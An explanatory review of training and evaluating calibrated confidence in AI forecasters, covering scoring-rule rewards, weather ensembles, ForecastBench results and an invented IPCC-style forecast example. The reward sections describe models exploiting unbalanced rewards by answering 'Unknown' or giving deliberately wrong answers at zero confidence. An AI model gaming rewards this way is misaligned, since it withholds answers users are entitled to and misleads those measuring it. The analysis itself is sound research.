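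The first attempt to teach a language model to state calibrated confidence in words used imitation rather than a reward for accurate probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each with the model's own answer and a confidence level to imitate. The confidence level was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of the same type, so if it got 20% of them right, every answer of that type was labeled 20%, even for the easy questions. The researchers considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but imitation was easier to do with OpenAI's tools.

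They then tested the model on unfamiliar arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its Brier score was 0.22. Always stating the single confidence that had worked best in training would have scored 0.34, and always stating 50% would have scored 0.25. The model was underconfident on these questions because it got far more of them right than it had of the training questions. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155, no better than the constant confidence from training, which scored 0.153.

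### "Beyond Binary Rewards"

A Brier penalty has a loophole if it is the whole reward. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by keeping the usual point for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. This average reward rises with p, and a deliberately wrong answer earns nothing, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that likelihood honestly. If that chance is 70%, the model earns 0.49 on average by stating 70% and 0.40 by stating 100%.

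The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. After writing its reasoning and answer, the model analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence as a number. The researchers then tested it on familiar questions and on five or six unfamiliar sets covering subjects such as trivia and science.

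| Training questions | Reward | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: calibration error (ECE) | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
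| | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration and hardly changed accuracy on familiar questions. With the usual reward, the HotpotQA model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. A model with that accuracy would have the same calibration error if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

The trained model was less good at recognising its mistakes. On HotpotQA its Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.24 it would have scored by stating 62% every time. On the unfamiliar questions it also scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always stating its average accuracy. It had learned something about which answers were wrong, but most of the improvement came from no longer claiming near-certainty.

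Training improved calibration more than asking the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues added the written analysis to the model trained only for right answers, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the model trained with the penalty, its error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers gave errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar questions, not much worse than with the Brier reward, but a developer would have to run two models.

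Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar questions remains high. An overconfident model with an error of 0.21 might be right only 59% of the time when it assigns an answer a probability of 80%. It could also assign such high probabilities to contradictory answers to the same question that they add up to more than 100%.

### Rewards that models can exploit

The balance between the point for a right answer and the penalty matters a great deal. Tan, Lin and colleagues compared different balances in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), mainly using a model with three billion parameters. They included a logarithmic penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. This is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit. The table gives accuracy on a version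 of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers, logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a double Brier penalty, a model that reports its true chance p of being right scores p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence scores zero, so it is the better answer in those cases. With the logarithmic penalty, "Unknown" scores higher whenever p is below about 65%. The models did give up on many questions they could have answered, especially hard ones.

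Doubling the Brier penalty hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it almost to zero on another. A developer who tried the reward only on the first set would have thought it safe.

Tan and colleagues also designed proper rewards that treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% lowers the model's expected reward by about 0.13, and stating 50% lowers it by about 0.05. With the Brier penalty, both errors lower it by 0.04. Models trained with the more cautious rewards were generally less overconfident. This could suit an AI advisor on flood defences, where false certainty may do more harm than excessive doubt. But on the easy questions in one mathematics set, training with the most cautious reward gave an accuracy of 33%, compared with 53% when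 training rewarded correctness alone.

### Several answers with probabilities

People who ask for policy advice often need to know about several possible outcomes, like those a climate ensemble provides. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give three different answers at once, each with a probability. They gave the model one point for each correct answer and subtracted the average Brier penalty for the three probabilities.

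On medical cases in which several diagnoses could fit the symptoms, the three-answer model's answers included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Asking a single-answer model three times gave fewer, 0.65, partly because that model often repeated itself. The three-answer model's probability for its first answer was well calibrated, with an error of 0.01. However, that first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

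The method worked worse on HotpotQA questions with missing evidence. The model's three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, but the model tended to give them probabilities that added up to 100%. The calibration error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a single-answer model trained with the Brier penalty. Training could have taught the model to leave some probability for unlisted answers, but did not. An AI advisor that describes three futures for a carbon market could make the same mistake, much as planners do when they assume that the range of climate model results covers every possible outcome.

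### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, so *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) had models state two confidences, one in the answer (a) and one in the reasoning (r). It kept the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* and subtracted a further penalty. The penalty is λ₁(a − r)² if the answer is right and λ₂r² if it is wrong, and the developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

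They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on unfamiliar questions. Its calibration error was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the earlier reward and 0.34 without training. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases. The older Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.16, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When one of each was picked at random, the right answer had the higher confidence 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if it had given 47%, its average accuracy, as its confidence in every answer.

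The extra penalty also makes the reward improper. If both weights are 0.5 and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating about 63%. Since language models are usually overconfident, a push towards lower numbers can improve their measured calibration, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

### Weather models trained to have the right spread

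The nearest working example in atmospheric science is a weather forecasting system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Developers trained early machine-learning weather models to minimise the squared error of a single forecast. When a storm's position is uncertain, a blurred average of the possible positions has the lowest squared error, so these models produced overly smooth forecasts and ensembles with too little spread.

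Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, instead trained a model to produce a good ensemble. They used a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for numerical forecasts:

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

M is the number of ensemble members, the x's are their forecasts, and y is the outcome. Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between the forecasts themselves.

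If the temperature turns out to be 20 °C, two members that both forecast 22 °C score 2, because they are two degrees out and have no spread. Members at 18 and 22 °C are also two degrees out, but their spread lowers the score to 1. Members at 14 and 26 °C are six degrees out and their spread subtracts only 3, so they score 3, which is worse than either of the other pairs. *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026) describes the same balance: the first term, for error, penalises an ensemble that is too wide, and an overconfident ensemble gains little from the second term, for spread.

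The CRPS is closely related to the Brier score. If the members each forecast 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", a share q of them forecast "yes", and the answer is yes, the first term is 1 − q and the second is q(1 − q). Their difference is (1 − q)², which is the Brier score for stating a probability of q.

In training, Lang and colleagues gave each member different random noise, and the model learned to turn the noise into plausible differences in the weather. They used ensembles of only two or four members, so they adjusted the scoring formula to remove the effect of the ensemble's small size. Under the standard adjustment, if every member but one is exactly right, the last can forecast anything without changing the score, so the researchers used a blend of the adjusted and original formulas.

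ECMWF has used the resulting system, AIFS ENS, for daily forecasts since 1 July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the medium-range errors of AIFS ENS and ECMWF's single-forecast AI model are typically 5–15% smaller than those of its physics-based forecasts. Precipitation forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. The AI systems also predict the positions of tropical cyclones better, but they underestimate the storms' strength. Lang and Magnusson found in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the physics-based ensemble still forecast wind speeds near the ground better. These results are for the first version of AIFS ENS, which ECMWF replaced on 12 May 2026.

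AIFS ENS has too much spread for several quantities, even though its training used a score that penalises this. The likely reason is that all members started from the same state in training, but in daily use they start from states that ECMWF disturbs by an amount chosen for the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors. ECMWF is investigating whether to rescale these disturbances. A system trained with a proper score can therefore be badly calibrated if conditions change after training, which is also a risk for AI advisors.

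### From weather ensembles to language models

Researchers have begun using the CRPS to train language models that predict numbers. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) has the model answer a question several times and treats the answers as an ensemble. The reward for each answer is how much worse the ensemble's score would be without it.

Suppose the right number is 20 and the model answers 22, 22 and 17. Together, the answers have a CRPS of about 1.22. Removing the 17 worsens the score to 2, while removing one of the 22s worsens it only to 1.25. The 17 therefore earns the largest reward, although it is furthest from the truth. Rewarding each answer for its own accuracy would have favoured the 22s and trained the model to give more uniform answers. With this method, repeating a question could become a better measure of uncertainty, because training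 rewards the model for varying its answers by the right amount.

*GPU Forecasters* (2026) uses both the CRPS and the Brier score to train a model to predict how much faster a piece of code will run. The task suits this method because a computer can measure the outcome immediately.

### Does the training carry over to policy advice?

All these methods need many questions with known answers. The question-answering experiments used between 15,000 and 25,000 training questions. The weather model learned from nearly 40 years of past weather, or more than 50,000 six-hour periods. A developer training an AI advisor on the effects of national carbon taxes would have at most a few dozen cases.

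The usual response is to train on other questions and hope that calibration carries over. The results above suggest that it partly does. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same in *ConfTuner* with a simpler method, which applies a Brier penalty directly to the probabilities a model assigns to the numbers from 0 to 100 when it states its confidence. They trained three models on HotpotQA. A Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on familiar questions, and its average error on four unfamiliar sets fell from 0.23 to 0.13. A Qwen model's error on the unfamiliar sets fell only from 0.31 to 0.25.

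But the unfamiliar questions in these studies were short ones with known answers, such as trivia and school mathematics. None of the tests covered forecasts or long pieces of policy advice. The models were also small, and larger ones may apply the skill better to unfamiliar questions.

Weather models offer some evidence that training on short forecasts can improve longer ones. Lang and colleagues trained a model on forecasts of up to three days, and it beat the physics-based ensemble on many measures two to three weeks ahead. In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026), training on two-day forecasts improved the CRPS by 5.6% at five days and 2.2% at fifteen. However, Lang and colleagues' model makes a 15-day forecast by repeating the same six-hour step 60 times, and the physics stays the same throughout. A forecast of a climate law's effects in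 2040 has no such repeating step, because governments, technologies and the law itself may change.

Developers can make training more like policy advice by using past events. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards AI agents with the Brier score on forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known. It divides the reward an agent loses into a part due to missing information, which better search can reduce, and a part due to misreporting what the available information implies, which better calibration can reduce. The questions must concern events that the model did not learn about in its earlier training, or the model will be rewarded for confidence that comes from memory.

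Conditional advice is harder to score. If an AI advisor gives a carbon tax a 70% chance of cutting a country's emissions by a tenth within five years, and parliament rejects the tax, nobody can calculate the reward. Training only on countries that adopted such a tax could mislead the model. If eight out of ten of them achieved the cut, the reward would train the model to estimate 80%. But governments may adopt the tax mainly where they expect it to work, so the true chance in an undecided country might be 50%, and no outcome in the training data would reveal the error.

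Developers could train a model on questions settled within a month, then test it on questions that took two years to see how well its calibration holds for more distant outcomes. If its calibration error grew steadily with the time questions took to settle, they would have a reason to widen its longer forecasts, but they would still have to guess how far the trend continues beyond the longest questions on record.

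## Live forecasting: AI probabilities scored against later events

A developer can rule out remembered answers by asking an AI advisor about future events, then scoring its probabilities once the outcomes are known. The best-known test of this kind is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It also compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with some of the best records in forecasting contests.

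### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench releases 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a program generates half of them from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. One example was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming month than its recent average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and included whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

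On the main leaderboard, developers may use search, several models or any other tool, and forecasters see the market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. A second leaderboard tests models without prices or tools. New systems appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, when enough questions have settled for a fairly reliable ranking.

Systems that entered at different times answered different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those that got easier ones. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, which for market questions is the squared error of the market price. Suppose system A has a Brier score of 0.04 on questions where the market scores 0.02, and system B has 0.12 on questions where the market scores 0.13. A has the better raw score, but B ranks higher because it did better than the market by 0.01, while A did worse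 by 0.02.

Questions from data series have no market price, so the researchers fit a statistical model:

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + error

Here aᵢ describes the forecaster and dⱼ the difficulty of the question. The model can compare two forecasters who never answered the same question, as long as they are linked through questions they share with other forecasters. It assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone.

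Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) at first called the index a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score, but later corrected this. If a single event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70. This incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears over hundreds of questions because the leaderboard takes the square root of the average Brier score.

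### Why tests on past events leak

Testing on past events is faster than live forecasting, but the developer must stop the system from finding out what happened, which is hard. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They set its search service to return nothing later than a chosen date. But a search about the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of July 2024, returned its share price from July 2025 because the web page displayed a live price. A search about a chess player returned results from tournaments held months after the cutoff.

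The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and their checks suggest that this hardly affected their main results. But for one model, OpenAI's OSS-120b, 17% of searches returned leaked information, which affected 57% of the questions. It had the best Brier score of all the models tested, but the researchers dismissed that score as illusory.

ForecastBench avoids the problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, but developers have to wait for their results.

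### Parity with superforecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters led ForecastBench's main leaderboard with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

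"Statistically indistinguishable" means chance could easily explain the measured difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 41% of the time. For the other systems, the figure was 14–16%. These results do not prove equal accuracy, since a small real gap could also produce them. The institute says they fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

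Cassi's system combines several models. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes an earlier version that broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent information and asked o3 and GPT-5 for forecasts. Another model then reviewed their reasoning and produced a final forecast, which a model could revise if it was far from the market price. This revision step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the 0.017 gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters at the time. The system's general design was similar in July 2026. xAI used a simpler method, averaging eight forecasts from its model Grok.

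The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published any results by early December. The latest comparison with new human forecasts comes from Metaculus. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of them still beat every individual AI system in the summer contest.

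AI systems also do well in contests open to the public. In August 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

### An old human baseline and many AI entries

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that comparing them with constantly improving AI systems is unfair. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. It points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments found that teams do better. It also objects that many questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike those decision-makers ask.

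The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on extrapolation and becomes less reliable with time. But the gap is also closing in the Metaculus results, which use fresh human forecasts, so the old baseline probably isn't the only reason for parity. Good Judgment said Metaculus's professionals had led AI by a large margin in every quarterly contest, which was fair in early 2025 but not in 2026.

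The published index also depends on which questions are in the pool. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the ForecastBench data, traced the fall to harder questions entering the pool. A reader comparing the two scores might think the superforecasters had got worse.

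AI developers have also had many chances to win. Dominus analysed 527 entries, nearly all of them from AI systems, and the best of many entries ranks first partly by luck. Suppose 20 systems are equally accurate, but their measured Brier scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.005. On average, the winner will look about 0.009 better than it is. The effect is smaller if the systems' errors are correlated, because chance then tends to shift their scores in the same direction.

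### Copying the market price

Some models do well on market questions by repeating the price they see. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. They said that repeating the price reveals little about a model's forecasting ability. Good Judgment objects that the July announcement included no analysis of whether the leading systems were doing the same.

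Both the superforecasters and the AI systems saw market prices, so Dominus asked whether either side improved on them. A forecaster who submitted the price shown would have had an index of 70.9 on market questions, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above that baseline, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it.

In a stricter test, 442 of the 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. However, this test appears to use the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was newer and more accurate than the price forecasters saw (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). The test therefore probably overstates how many entries did worse than the price they were given. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right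 standard for systems that can search the web.

Before the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better than the market. Dominus argues that these two results deserve more weight because others had already singled out both forecasters. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out after it ranked first on what were probably many of the same questions.

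Tests that hide the market price from the AI are more direct. Alur and colleagues blocked their system from the main prediction market sites and asked it about markets that were still open. On the 64 that soon closed, the system's Brier score was 0.100 and the market's was 0.111, but 64 outcomes are too few to show which was better. On 1,610 forecasts about past events in heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI forecast, scored 0.106, which suggests that the AI forecasts contained information missing from the price.

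In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) compared four AI systems with a simple rule that needs no AI. The rule uses the market price where there is one and past frequencies for questions from data series. Only Murphy's own system was significantly better than this rule overall, and most of its advantage came from the data-series questions.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest rate decisions and relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they were certain of a rate cut and the market's probability was a little over 90%. But being certain instead of 92% sure improves the Brier score by only 0.006, and one correct forecast is little evidence of skill.

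Using a market price is sensible when one exists, because it helps the person asking for a forecast. But most detailed policy questions have no market, so a score achieved with prices is a poor guide to how well an AI advisor would answer them.

### Accuracy is not calibration

ForecastBench ranks systems by accuracy. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so two systems with the same score can differ in calibration. Suppose one system assigns 89% probability to its predictions and is right 89% of the time, while another assigns 75% and is right 93% of the time. Both score about 0.10. The second system is badly calibrated but better at picking out what will happen, and if it assigned 93% instead, its score would improve to 0.07.

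Alur and colleagues corrected their system for this kind of excessive caution. Ten AI agents searched and made forecasts separately, and a supervising agent looked for further evidence where they disagreed. The researchers then applied a form of Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction, which moved each probability away from 50%:

corrected odds = (original odds)^√3

The correction raises a forecast of 60% to 67% and one of 80% to 92%, and leaves 50% unchanged. On 498 past ForecastBench questions, it lowered the AI system's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. The superforecasters scored 0.111, so the system moved from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, though the final difference was not statistically significant.

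A fair comparison between AI and human forecasts has to apply the same correction to both. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, an earlier AI system beat a human crowd, 0.093 to 0.095 (lower is better), only because its developers corrected the AI forecasts and not the crowd's. Without the correction, the system scored 0.100. Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, and their AI system stayed ahead.

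The best exponent for the superforecasters was 1.72, close to √3, so their median forecast was also too cautious. Alur and colleagues think AI models are cautious because of how developers train them on human feedback. Combining forecasts may also make them too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, find independent evidence and each reach 70%. Their average is 70%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify about 84%.

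The same correction makes a well-calibrated system's forecasts worse. If an event has an 80% chance, changing the forecast to 92% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.014. When Alur and colleagues fitted the correction to a different set of questions instead of using √3, the score improved only to 0.110. Murphy found no clear overall benefit from correcting forecasts made with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cassi doesn't correct its forecasts because it considers current models broadly well calibrated. The institute's posts include no figures to check this.

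Murphy reports a calibration error (ECE) of 0.083 for the system on 154 outcomes from 80 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated system would typically show an error of about 0.08 in a sample that small if its forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins. The result is therefore not evidence of poor calibration, but it is too imprecise to rule it out.

Good average calibration can also hide errors in particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. People's combined forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A developer should therefore check an AI advisor's energy forecasts separately from its sports forecasts.

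None of these tests includes ranges, which climate scientists usually use to report projections. ForecastBench planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, but the institute doesn't appear to have published results from them. Such a question might require forecasters to give a figure that a share price has a 95% chance of staying below. With many answers, researchers could measure coverage, which here means how often the outcomes stay below the forecast figures.

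### From months to decades

Forecasting contests provide outcomes much faster than climate projections, which yield a few overlapping results over decades. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 contest, all settled between January and May. If the questions were independent and a system had given every event a 66% chance, researchers could estimate the actual frequency of such events to within about five percentage points. If the questions were instead divided evenly among ten probability levels, the margin near 66% would be about 17 points. Combining several contests would give a useful check, but developers may have replaced the system by then.

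Most of the scored questions settle within months, and long-term questions that settle early can give a biased sample. For example, ForecastBench has asked whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. That question can settle as "yes" at any time before the deadline, but as "no" only once the deadline passes. If researchers scored only the long-term questions that had already settled, systems that lean towards "yes" would look more accurate than they are.

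A good forecasting record in one subject may also not carry over to another. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that superforecasters, despite their strong record in geopolitics, were among those who underestimated progress most. Many of these errors had the same cause, so they are not independent evidence of poor forecasting. But advice on a climate law's effects in 2040 also depends on technologies that may change faster than past experience suggests, and one wrong assumption could make many forecasts wrong at once.

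Policy advice also requires conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to emissions if a parliament adopts a carbon tax. People at the institute told Alexander (2026), author of *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that its test about a year earlier had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

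Even accurate conditional forecasts may not show what a policy causes, since governments choose when to adopt it. The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, much as climate scientists run the same model under two emissions scenarios. They can then compare an AI system's forecast with the measured effect of the decision. A system that fails in the game would be a doubtful guide to real policy. Success would be weaker evidence of how well it would forecast real policy, because the rules of an economy, unlike those of the game, can change.

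## A worked example: an AI policy forecast reported and scored in the IPCC manner

Suppose a regional government has to decide how much generating capacity to build and asks an AI advisor what peak electricity demand will be in 2031. The region, models and forecasts in this example are invented. The government specifies one scenario, in which the economy grows by 2% a year and new data centres add 3 gigawatts (GW) of demand by 2031.

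### From 500 answers to a range

The advisor puts the question to five AI models from different developers. It uses ten prompts, which differ in their wording and background documents, and runs each prompt ten times on each model. The 500 best estimates average 50 GW and differ for three reasons:

| Source of difference | Variance (GW²) |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same prompt | 1 |
| Changing the prompt | 1 |
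| Changing the model | 4 |

The five models' average answers are 48, 48, 50, 52 and 52 GW. Their squared differences from 50 add up to 16, and dividing by four (one less than the number of models, the usual correction for a small sample) gives the variance of 4. The total variance is 6, so the standard deviation is √6, or about 2.45 GW. If the answers follow a normal distribution, their 5–95% range is

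50 ± 1.645 × 2.45 ≈ 46 to 54 GW

Five models are too few to estimate this range precisely. Even if they were a random sample of possible models, a 95% confidence interval for the variance between models would run from about 1.4 to 33. The limits of the range could then lie anywhere from 3 to 10 GW either side of 50. Running each prompt a hundred times instead of ten would not help.

Real models tend to vary little when asked the same question again. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's probabilities for 50 events had an average standard deviation of about four percentage points over five runs. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and differences between the repeated runs accounted for only about 4% of the total variance, though that share also depends on how much the questions differ. Changes in wording can matter more.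 *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of a prompt moved a model's ratings by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, while swapping synonyms made little difference.

### Wording the forecast

The range of 46 to 54 GW would have a 90% chance of containing the peak if real demand behaved like one more answer from the ensemble. That assumption is doubtful because all five models may have learned from the same outdated forecasts of data centre growth, and the spread of repeated answers doesn't reflect the chance of an unusually cold winter. The IPCC had similar doubts about its climate models in 2013, so it kept their 90% range but called it "likely". The advisor likewise keeps the range of 46 to 54 GW and calls it "likely".

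For a normal distribution, this step raises the standard deviation from 2.45 to as much as 4.2 GW and the variance from 6 to about 18, so it can cover omitted errors with a variance of up to 12. If records show that weather moves the peak with a standard deviation of 2 GW, weather accounts for 4 of the 12. A more careful advisor would add that 4 to the models' variance, which widens the range to about 45–55 GW. The advisor would then use the weaker word only for omissions that nobody can measure.

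An ordinary program should turn the probability into a word such as "likely", because Petridis and colleagues found that language models don't use these words quite as people do.

The advisor also needs a confidence level, which it could set by a published rule of the kind that *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* proposes for human authors. Here the evidence is medium, because the region has good demand records but few places have seen data centres grow this fast. Agreement is also medium, because the models' averages differ by up to 4 GW. The rule therefore gives medium confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to report the certainty of a conditional finding separately from that of its conditions, so the advisor must not mix doubts about the growth scenario into the range. The full statement might read:

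> If the economy grows by 2% a year and new data centres add 3 GW, the region's peak electricity demand in 2031 is likely (at least a 66% chance) to be between 46 and 54 GW (medium confidence). The central estimate is 50 GW. There is up to a 34% chance that the peak falls outside this range. Confidence is medium because few regions have seen data centres grow this fast and the five AI models differ by up to 4 GW. The models may share mistakes, and the spread of their answers does not include unusual weather or major changes in technology. The 66% figure already allows for these limitations. This forecast does not estimate how likely the growth scenario is.

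The sentence about the word "likely" is there because readers who see "medium confidence" may otherwise discount the range a second time.

The advisor should also publish its prompts, answers and calculations, as its equivalent of an IPCC traceable account. Its explanations need checking as well as its numbers. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, GPT-5.4 listed factors that made each event more or less likely. When a factor recurred in another run, it pointed in the same direction 86% of the time. Some of the reasons can therefore change between runs even when the final probabilities are stable.

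### Scoring the range

Early in 2032 the region publishes its actual peak, and anyone can score the forecast. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain a suitable measure, the interval score:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × miss

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range, and α is the stated chance that the outcome falls outside it. The miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer limit, or zero if the outcome is inside the range. Lower scores are better. Each gigawatt of width adds 1 point. For a 66% range, α is 0.34, so each gigawatt of miss adds 2/0.34, or about 5.9 points. For a 90% range, each gigawatt of miss would add 20 points, because the penalty for a miss rises with the certainty the forecaster claims.

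Suppose another advisor had reported a likely range of 48 to 52 GW:

| Actual peak | Score for 46–54 GW | Score for 48–52 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 51 GW | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 53 GW | 8.0 | 4 + 5.9 × 1 = 9.9 |
| 56 GW | 8 + 5.9 × 2 = 19.8 | 4 + 5.9 × 4 = 27.5 |

The narrower range scores better if the peak is within about 2.7 GW of 50, and the wider one scores better otherwise. Which is better on average depends on how much uncertainty the models leave out. If the true standard deviation is 4.2 GW, the wider range has an expected score of 12.5 and the narrower one 14.1, where lower is better. If the models' own spread of 2.45 GW is right, the narrower range does better, with an expected score of 7.4 compared with 8.6.

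The interval score is a proper scoring rule. Raising the upper limit slightly adds 1 point per gigawatt for the extra width, and subtracts 5.9 points per gigawatt whenever the peak lies above the limit. These effects cancel on average when the chance of a higher peak is 1/5.9, or 17%. The same holds for the lower limit, so the advisor gets the best expected score by setting the limits where they believe the peak has a 17% chance of falling outside on each side.

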